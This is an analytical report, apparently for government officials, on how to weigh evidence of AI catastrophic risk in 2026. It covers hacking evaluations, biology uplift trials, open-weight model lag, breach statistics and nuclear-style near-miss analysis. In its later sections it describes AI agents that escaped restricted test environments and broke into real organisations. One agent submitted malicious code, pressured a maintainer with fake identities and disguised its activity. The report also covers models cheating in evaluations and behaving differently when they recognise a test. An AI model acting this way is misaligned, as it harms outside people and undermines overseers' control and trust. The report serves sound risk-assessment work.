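OpenAI's own assessment moved in the same direction. Under its safety framework, one way a model can reach the "Critical" level for hacking is by being able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level. In November, OpenAI concluded in the GPT-6.2 system card, its report on the release's tests and safeguards, that both models in the release met the threshold. AISI says its results support the rating. The statement about Astra could have reflected doubts about the tests as much as the model's ability, whereas the GPT-6.2 rating is a finding that the models have reached the Critical level.

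OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent, repeated attempts may alert OpenAI's monitors, and an intrusion that takes hours gives those monitors many chances to step in. The refusal rate alone therefore cannot show whether the safeguards kept pace with the model's ability.

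Those safeguards protect only models that stay under the developer's control. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight model of June 2026 trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. If the gap stays the same, open models will match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between about March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable ability that year. Governments can therefore roughly foresee when the second premise may become true for many more people. Real attacks have so far been less sophisticated. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but no new kinds of weakness being exploited (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

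For loss of control, the second premise concerns what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. AISI instructed the models to attack Zero Energy, so their success does not show that they would attack anything uninstructed. But their ability makes any such tendency more dangerous, because a model that can move through a network could also reach systems its operators meant to keep it away from.

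### Biological misuse and the laboratory

In biology, high test scores came well before any good evidence of practical effect. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming most virology experts on written questions, but, as METR (2026) observes, this did not show whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Written questions describe the problem clearly, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately, and then carry out the advice by hand.

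The best direct test so far is a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

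Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could detect only a very large effect. By a standard approximation, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripling it. The result is still some evidence against a doubling. If about 5% of novices would succeed without AI, four successes in the AI group are roughly three times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate.

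The results on individual parts of the work were less reassuring. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, reports a positive trend, with the AI group doing better on 16 of 17 parts. Chance would almost never produce this result if the parts were independent, but the same people attempted all of them, so a slightly more able group could do better on nearly every one. The results suggest that mid-2025 models may have helped novices a little but probably did not enable many of them to finish the whole job.

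A study of work done at a computer had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than experts, and better than novices with only the internet, despite the models' safeguards. The two studies are consistent if manual skill and practical judgement are now the main obstacles for a novice. In that case, higher scores on written biology tests should change the estimate of risk only slightly, because models had already largely removed the obstacle those tests measure.

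The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and several generations have followed, so it is already dated as evidence about current systems. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that such trials cannot fit into commercial release schedules and proposes running one about every six months to check whether quicker tests still predict practical results. It also says researchers do not know whether trials overstate or understate the real-world effect. The participants were undergraduates, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026). A determined group with some training might gain more from AI than they did, or might gain less because it needs less help. Testing that would take a different study, and GovAI urges researchers to start designing studies that measure how much AI helps experts.

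Developers have had to decide on safeguards without waiting for such studies. A government should therefore not treat the protections they added in 2025 as separate evidence that novices can now build weapons. It would learn more by finding out what result would have let the developer rule out the danger, and how close the model came to that result.

### Why test scores mislead

Once models score close to 100% on a test, the score cannot show further progress, and developers may appear to have slowed down when they have not. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The second score is more useful because it leaves room for improvement and such recent flaws are less likely to have appeared in the model's training data. The Zero Energy test stopped being useful on its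 first use, at least for measuring whether a frontier model can succeed, but time and cost can still show progress on it. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for its successor.

Testing can also understate what a model can do, as it does under AISI's low token cap. AISI keeps the cap because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. Versions of a model with the same name can also differ in ability. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's earlier ranges, which the version AISI first tested could not do. A success therefore deserves more weight than a failure, because it proves that the ability exists under the test conditions, while a failure may mean only that the testers stopped too soon.

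When a model recognises that it is being tested, its successes are still good evidence of what it can do, because it cannot break into a network by pretending. Its failures and good behaviour are weaker evidence, because it might be hiding an ability or behaving well only because it expects to be watched. Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a model that believes its target is simulated may attack more freely than it would attack a real one. As models get better at telling tests from reality, assessors should therefore give less weight to good behaviour and poor performance, unless they can check that the model was trying.

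Outsiders cannot test models they do not know about. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the system card on 17 November. A result that arrives a few days before release leaves a government almost no time to act, and the test date is weak evidence of when the ability first appeared inside the company. AISI has also not yet reported results on Zero Energy for any other developer's models. A ranking based on public results may misplace the frontier, and a lull in published scores may reflect only what companies chose to release or submit.

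### Which results should change an estimate

The official in the earlier example sees a 5% chance that the risk has risen to a high level. Suppose a new model scores 100% on a test where the last one scored 98%. If that score was 95% likely given a rise in risk and 90% likely without one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06 and the 5% becomes 5.3%. Suppose instead that a model breaks into several different networks with its public safeguards on, while security teams are trying to stop it. If that was 30% likely given a rise in risk and 3% likely without one, the ratio is 10 and the 5% becomes about 34%. These percentages are invented, but the second test is far more informative because it bears on all three premises.

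Zero Energy falls between these cases. It should greatly raise estimates of what frontier models can do in a network, because the result surprised the people who built the test and an older model failed under the same general conditions. It should raise the estimate of catastrophic risk by less, since the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and breaking into one company is a long way from disabling a country's power supply. A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 seems defensible, which would take the official from 5% to somewhere between 10% and 14%. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly had to revise its forecasts upwards this year. Officials should allow for this repeated underestimation when they decide what to expect next.

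In biology, a large trial in which current models clearly helped novices finish the whole laboratory workflow would justify a big change in the risk estimate, as would good evidence that AI removes a bottleneck for trained people, but another record on a written test would not. One failed attempt to draw out a dangerous ability on a small budget is very weak evidence that a model lacks it. A failure deserves much more weight if a skilled team spent heavily, used the strongest version of the model with its safeguards off, and had shown that its methods could draw out the same kind of ability in other models.

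## Access to AI, real attacks and the state of defences

A model that can break into a test network does no damage until someone uses it against a real one, and the damage then depends on the defences it meets. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe a chain of five steps in which a developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use succeeds, and wider damage follows. In one example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, gets into the company's systems and sells weapons data to a hostile state. The company could lower the risk from the model without changing it by making its staff's contact details harder to find, training them to spot such emails, or keeping false documents on its servers so that thieves cannot trust what they steal.

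The risk also depends on how fast a country can repair the damage from an attack. An attack on a power grid may be a catastrophe if the power stays off for weeks, but not if engineers restore it by evening. An assessment of defences should therefore cover recovery as well as keeping attackers out.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that governments will have to rely more on these later steps because AI capabilities become cheaper and harder to control. In 2020, the computing to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

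### How quickly access spreads

The usual measure of access is the lag between the best closed models, which only their developers can run, and the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at an average of four months for January to May 2026, on an index that combines many tests, which it compares to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in hacking. In October the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, which is at the upper end of AISI's range of four to seven months.

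The measured lag depends on the tests. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably better reflect what open models can do on unfamiliar problems.

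If open models lag the best closed models by six months, defenders have about six months to use the closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model. If the lag falls to four months, they lose two of those months. The same lag means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six and a half months behind can handle tasks only about 40% as long as the best models can.

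Many attackers do not need the best models. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Some use older open models with weak safeguards, along with software that gives the model tools and keeps track of its work. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw in the handling of database queries. Other attackers buy access to models from illegal resellers. The lag therefore shows when a new ability will become freely available, but it is a poor measure of how many people use existing ones.

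### Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro raised the risk

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

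Moonshot's decision lowered the risk compared with publishing the same model without the removal, but only modestly, because the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor. The effect depends on the attacker. If real success rates matched the test scores, a criminal willing to attack anyone could make up for the lost ability by attacking about 12% more targets. But someone determined to break into one particular power company might need the skill that was removed.

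Removing material from the training data should also protect for longer than teaching a model to refuse. Bernardi and colleagues note that some methods of removing knowledge are harder to undo than ordinary safeguards. Someone could still train Kimi K3.1 Pro on the missing material, but they would need the data and the skill.

Releasing the weights probably raised the risk of misuse compared with not publishing them. The size of the increase depends on what attackers could already download, and the predecessor's 33% is a poor guide to that because GLM-5.3 was also available. The release gave attackers little that was new if GLM-5.3 would have scored 80% on the same test, but a lot if it would have scored 50%. To find out, an assessor would need to run both models on the same test with the same budget. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that Kimi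 K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index of ability on 3 December, but a general index is not enough to compare models' hacking ability.

Another developer would probably have published a similar model before long. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that AI systems for finding software flaws are likely to spread, and that containing any single model won't prevent this. On that view, the release brought the danger forward by some months, which still matters because defenders could have used that time. The Decoder reports that AISI describes the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

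### Evidence from real attacks

British officials expected a rise in attacks before they saw one. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The position was much the same on 3 November, when the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). Three weeks later, officials said in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

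The statements may be about different kinds of attack. In early November officials were looking for a rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered flaws, but the attacks they described later used old, familiar flaws. Reports from victims may also have taken weeks to arrive. Either way, a minister who was reassured on 3 November by the lack of a rise was relying on evidence that was already out of date.

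The NCSC has fairly good evidence that AI was involved. Its staff identified the tools, which are frameworks that security testers built to check their own defences and that attackers have adopted. Martin says Artex is receiving the most attention, and reports that attackers apparently used it to compromise the European Commission in October. These frameworks search exhaustively and generate a lot of traffic, so defenders can recognise them. This could also inflate the count, because a clumsy automated attack is easier to notice than a careful human one.

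Neither Martin nor Johnson gives a figure for the rise, but there is a better baseline for serious attacks. Earlier in 2026 the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, roughly the same rate as since the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). A clear rise in that rate would be stronger evidence about catastrophic risk than a rise in attacks of all sizes.

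### Japan's surge in breach reports

Japan publishes the figures that the British account lacks. Companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national regulator, published these counts in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The daily rates are calculated from its monthly totals.

| Period in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day | Reports affecting over 1 million people |
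|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about nine times the spring rate. Part of that increase comes from duplicate reports, because when a contractor loses a client's data, both companies may report the same event. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on one customer-data service that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

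Publicity may have added to the total. On 7 October the Commission issued a public alert about large leaks, which could have led companies to check their records and find older intrusions. The counts use the report date, so an August intrusion discovered in October appears in the October figure.

Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı* (2026) gives a separate count of 193 incidents in October, 138% more than in September. This is a smaller increase than in the regulator's daily rate, which rose roughly fivefold. The two sources may cover different companies, but the difference would be expected if many of the regulator's reports described the same events.

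A change in reporting habits is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If companies had only become more willing to report minor breaches, the number of very large ones should have changed little. But in 16 days the regulator received 22 reports of breaches that each affected more than a million people, compared with 19 in the previous six months. Some of the 22 may be duplicates too, but if the rate of very large breaches had stayed the same, nearly all of them would have to be.

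Attackers have also changed their targets. The November survey in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* found that 52 of 237 breaches were at business cloud services, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. A criminal who breaks into one such service can reach the data of many companies, so the harm can grow much faster than the number of attacks. Attackers may have moved to Japan from other countries, which would raise the Japanese figures without any rise worldwide. But a simple move between countries is less likely because South Korea's breach reports for 2026 had already reached more than double the 2025 total by late November, according to Yoo (2026), in *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어*.

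The link to AI is the weakest part of the Japanese evidence. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports only that people think AI helped with many of the breaches, and Japan's National Cybersecurity Office calls its use a possibility, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026). One criminal group with a new way into a popular product could cause a similar jump without AI. The regulator could help establish whether AI contributed by publishing the date of each intrusion, grouping reports that share a cause, and recording any signs that attackers used known AI frameworks.

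The evidence supports the view that attacks have really increased, though probably less than ninefold in Japan, and that AI likely contributed. It should raise estimates of ordinary cybercrime a good deal but estimates of catastrophic risk by less, since stealing customer records is far from a catastrophe. It also shows that criminals now use AI agents routinely, which an official could reasonably have doubted a year ago. The NCSC had forecast that AI tools would enable more attackers to break into systems. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it adds that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, so the increase seems to come from greater capability rather than worse intentions.

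### What would have stopped the attacks

The NCSC believes that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen, because the attackers used known weaknesses that organisations should have fixed. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office also found several breaches that apparently resulted from poor basic security (Umebayashi, 2026, *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起*).

This is reassuring about what defences can do, but much less so about the defences organisations have in place. The weaknesses had often existed for years and did little harm while nobody had time to look for them, but with AI, looking takes little time. The NCSC's judgement also covers only the attacks it knows about, and those that good practice would not have stopped may be the hardest to detect.

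Investigators could record, for each serious incident, whether the government's basic security standards would have prevented it. The share of incidents that were preventable would be a useful indicator. If that share fell from nearly all to three-quarters, attackers would be getting past defences that used to work, and advice to follow the standards would no longer be enough.

Officials disagree less than they seem to about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. The NCSC's annual report gives defenders the structural advantage, because they control their own networks and can decide what behaviour is acceptable on them. One of the NCSC's senior officials warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Both views can be right if the defenders' advantage depends on work that most organisations have not done.

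### Measuring defences

Assessors publish detailed scores for what AI models can do, but they have far fewer measurements of defences against those models. Three indicators would help: the time organisations take to install security fixes, the share of dangerous DNA orders that suppliers catch, and the time essential services take to recover in a drill.

The best recent evidence comes from attacks built from published software fixes. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the source code before users receive the update containing it, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Because they were ready before the updates arrived, even people who installed every update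 immediately would have been exposed for a time.

Time to patch should therefore include both the time the developer takes to deliver a fix after publishing it and the time the user then takes to install it. Assessors should compare the total with the time attackers need. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reported an NCSC warning that the time attackers need had already fallen to days and could fall to hours. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies.

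Suppose attackers need two days to exploit a published fix and a hospital takes 30 days to install it. The hospital is exposed for 28 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two hours, exposure rises by less than two days. If the hospital then installs the fix in three days instead of 30, exposure falls by 27 days. For slow organisations, most of the danger from AI comes from the larger number of flaws and attackers, and faster patching would still remove most of the exposure.

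Patching quickly can also disrupt systems. Johnson reports that American policymakers are looking into outages that widespread patching appears to have partly caused. Regulators should record failed updates alongside patching times, or they may reward organisations for fast updates that break their own systems.

The number of fixes is a poor substitute for a measure of how long fixes take. The developers of Linux, the operating system on which much of the internet runs, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn. Computers are safer where people install those fixes, but attackers can use the list of fixes to target computers that don't have them. Repeated scans would be more informative. The British government has used frontier AI to search its own live networks and found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. Running the same model over the same networks a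 year later would show whether the networks had improved, whereas a newer model might find more problems because it searches better.

DNA purchases are a useful point of control for biological weapons. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. A government could test this screening by placing disguised orders, made safe in advance, and recording how many the suppliers catch. It would also need to know how much of the market screens orders, since a buyer refused by one supplier can try another. If AI gives more novices the necessary knowledge, screening with a high catch rate would keep some of them from obtaining the materials.

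Recovery drills test the last step in the chain, restoring service. The operator of a water system or payment network would shut down its main computers in a controlled exercise, restore service from backups and record how long this took. A written recovery plan is much weaker evidence, because staff may discover only during a drill that the backups are incomplete or depend on the system that has failed. The slowest operators matter most for catastrophic risk, and a sector average would hide them.

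### When a finding of low risk expires

The safeguards inside AI companies are harder for outsiders to measure. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where its models act against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well.

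METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted one of the main safeguards too much.

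How long a risk estimate stays low depends on why it is low. Suppose two developers each have a model that tries to cause a catastrophe. The first model is capable of succeeding in 1 situation out of 1,000, and nothing would stop it. The second is capable of succeeding in 1 out of 10, but safeguards would stop 99 of every 100 such attempts. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If both developers then build models capable of succeeding every time, the chance rises to 100% for the first developer and 1% for the second, provided the safeguards work equally well on the stronger model.

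In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A developer therefore cannot assume that the safeguards it tested on one model will work equally well on the next.

Anthropic's finding described its models as of July, and METR's review appeared in late October. At the recent rate of progress, the length of software task that frontier AI can complete would have nearly doubled in between. Neither document helps much in judging a stronger model that Anthropic trained afterwards. A government that relies on a finding of low risk should ask which models it covers and how much it depends on those models' limitations. If it depends mostly on them, the finding should lapse as soon as the developer starts using a more capable model, even one it has not released.

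## What incidents and near misses show

In July and August 2026, several AI developers and testers disclosed that AI agents taking hacking tests had broken into real organisations' systems, or tried to. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. Capability tests are weak evidence of what a model will do uninstructed. These incidents are some of the first evidence of uninstructed behaviour from outside a simulation.

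### The summer 2026 incidents

The most serious case began while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in an environment meant to restrict their internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found a flaw in an internal service and used it to get online from 8 July. They then looked for material that would help them solve the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

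OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the internal service. They made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were online again a day later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI told it where the attack had probably come from.

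AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models and had deliberately given them internet access. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against outside people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

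Several other cases came from tests by one contractor, Irregular. A misconfiguration left its supposedly closed test environment connected to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models attacked a real website because the site's address happened to match the name of the test's fictional target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents. In each, Claude had been told as part of the test that it was in a simulation without internet access. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company during the same testing that led to three of these incidents, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*.

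### Bad behaviour or bad test conditions

Some people take these events as proof that capable AI systems act beyond their instructions, while others blame how companies ran the tests. A UK ministerial statement of 7 September 2026 (HCWS314) stresses the test conditions, misconfiguration and lack of standard precautions, but also says that advances in AI create new dangers if safeguards lag behind.

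Test conditions explain the Irregular cases fairly well, since an agent that attacks a target it has been told is simulated is doing roughly what the tester asked. Anthropic still judged that its models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The OpenAI case is harder to explain this way, because the agents had to defeat controls to get online and the same kind of behaviour had already appeared outside hacking tests. In May, an agent in a training run could not reach the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried, unsuccessfully, to get them by exploiting an internal service.

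That task was impossible by mistake, which somewhat supports the view that bad set-ups are to blame. AISI made a similar error in some of its runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs, agents broke the limits even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI had also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, according to a 21 July post listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, so it already knew about some rule-breaking before it found the attacks on outsiders.

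If test conditions alone explained the attacks on outsiders, those attacks should almost disappear once testers close the network, set solvable tasks and state the limits clearly. If the models have a general tendency to overstep, some attacks should remain, even when a model has good evidence that its target is real. More capable models should then also attack more often, because they can find more ways to do it, unless their training has improved.

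AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this before its release. According to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026), AISI used other AI models to simulate everything outside the agent, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was given a smaller set of tests.

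AISI then told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, the number of full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain most, but not all, of the attacks in those scenarios. A rate of 8% after a clear instruction is still high for software that a company might run thousands of times, although ordinary work would rarely be as likely to provoke an attack.

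OpenAI reported more favourable results from its own evaluations, in which Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be right if Astra behaves better across ordinary work but worse when it is stuck on a difficult hacking task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

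The strongest evidence of a real tendency comes from AISI's replays of the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent from just before it submitted its malicious code, this time with a simulated internet. They edited its summary of its own work to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, although when asked directly it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

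Evidence of harm had no measurable effect on Mythos 5's behaviour, but an explicit ban stopped most attacks, much as clearer limits did with Astra. This suggests that instructions can prevent a lot of this behaviour, but only where somebody has thought to forbid it. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that an AI agent ran the project. Human developers who use such tools keep the same kind of file, so its presence was almost no evidence of that.

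Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, never attacked. This would be good news if it came from better training, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model recognising that its behaviour was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. To find out, assessors could compare attack rates in runs where the model's written reasoning showed no suspicion of a test, though a model might suspect a test without writing that down.

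Astra's awareness of the simulation may instead have raised its attack rate. AISI left Astra out of the replays because the model recognised simulations too often for the results to be reliable.

On balance, poor test conditions gave the agents the opportunity, and at least some models had a real tendency to take it. The incidents should raise estimates of the models' tendency to cause harm and of how weak defences are inside AI companies. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary use. AISI said in August that there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and publicly available models have safeguards that the testers had switched off. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that the findings still matter beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

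### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one. AISI's case could be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events during a single break-in. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, covers a model launch and mentions no resulting harm.

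Several incidents can also have one cause. The cases involving Anthropic, Meta and one of OpenAI's models all came from one contractor's faulty tests, so an official who counted them as three separate pieces of evidence would give that fault too much weight. AISI's runs were not fully independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left behind.

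The number of known incidents rises when people search more thoroughly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' runs and found three incidents. In August it discovered a fourth in a set of records that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not disclose it until September, so a count by disclosure date would place it about eight months late. Disclosures also tend to come in clusters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two testers announced further cases on the same day.

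Incident counts are hard to interpret without a denominator, and there is no agreed denominator for AI agents. Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The four incidents in 481 million Anthropic records amount to fewer than one in 100 million. Neither figure shows how often AI agents misbehave in general, because AISI's runs combined a very hard task with open internet access, while most of Anthropic's records showed no sign of internet access. A better denominator would be the hours that agents spend with real access to outside systems.

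The following invented figures show how a rising count can hide an improvement. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one agent.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 60 million |
| Reported incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 1 |
| Share of incidents that developers report | 25% | 50% |
| Actual incidents | 80 | 120 |
| Actual incidents per million agent-hours | 8 | 2 |

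Reported incidents tripled from the first year to the second, but people used agents six times as much, so the number of reported incidents per use halved. Developers also reported twice as large a share of incidents in the second year, so the actual rate fell by three-quarters.

The country is still not safer, because the total number of incidents rose from 80 to 120. If one incident in a thousand leads to a disaster, the yearly chance of at least one disaster rises from about 8% to about 11%. The incident rate per hour is the right figure for judging whether agents behave better, but the total, weighted by how serious the incidents could have been, matters more for overall risk.

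### How nuclear regulators measure a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, estimates how close each event at a nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor's core. Analysts start with a model of that plant, which sets out the combinations of failures that could damage the core and the probability of each failure. They treat the failures that happened as certain, keep the usual failure rates for the other equipment, and recalculate the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. This is called the conditional probability of core damage.

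Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the power grid and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the other generator fails 1 time in 50, and staff then fail to restore power in time on 1 occasion in 10, the conditional probability is 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least 1 in 1,000. This event would be significant even though the second generator worked and nothing was damaged.

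For a fault that goes unnoticed, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. There was no accident, but the Commission put the increase at about 6 in 1,000. Analysts can also add up a year's results. The total is more informative than a count of events because one very close call outweighs hundreds of trivial ones.

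If analysts applied this method to the attack by Mythos 5, they would treat the submission of malicious code as certain. They would then need the probabilities that the maintainer would accept the code, that enough people would install it, that the agent would use the access to disable something essential, and that nobody would stop it in time. Nobody has measured these probabilities. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. This shows which barrier held, but not how often it would hold.

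Nuclear analysts have decades of data on pumps and generators, and US law requires plants to report specified events. AI assessors have no comparable account of how a small failure could lead to a catastrophe, and much of what they know about near misses depends on what companies choose to publish. A new model can also make last year's failure rates obsolete. Unlike a broken pump, an AI agent can respond to a barrier. In one incident, after someone publicly challenged malicious code, the agent involved edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Multiplying the failure rates of separate barriers would understate the danger from a system that keeps trying other routes.

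Investigators could still do a simpler version now by recording which barriers failed, which held and why. They could also measure some of the missing probabilities. For example, testers could submit harmless changes disguised as attacks to software projects that consent, and record how many the reviewers catch.

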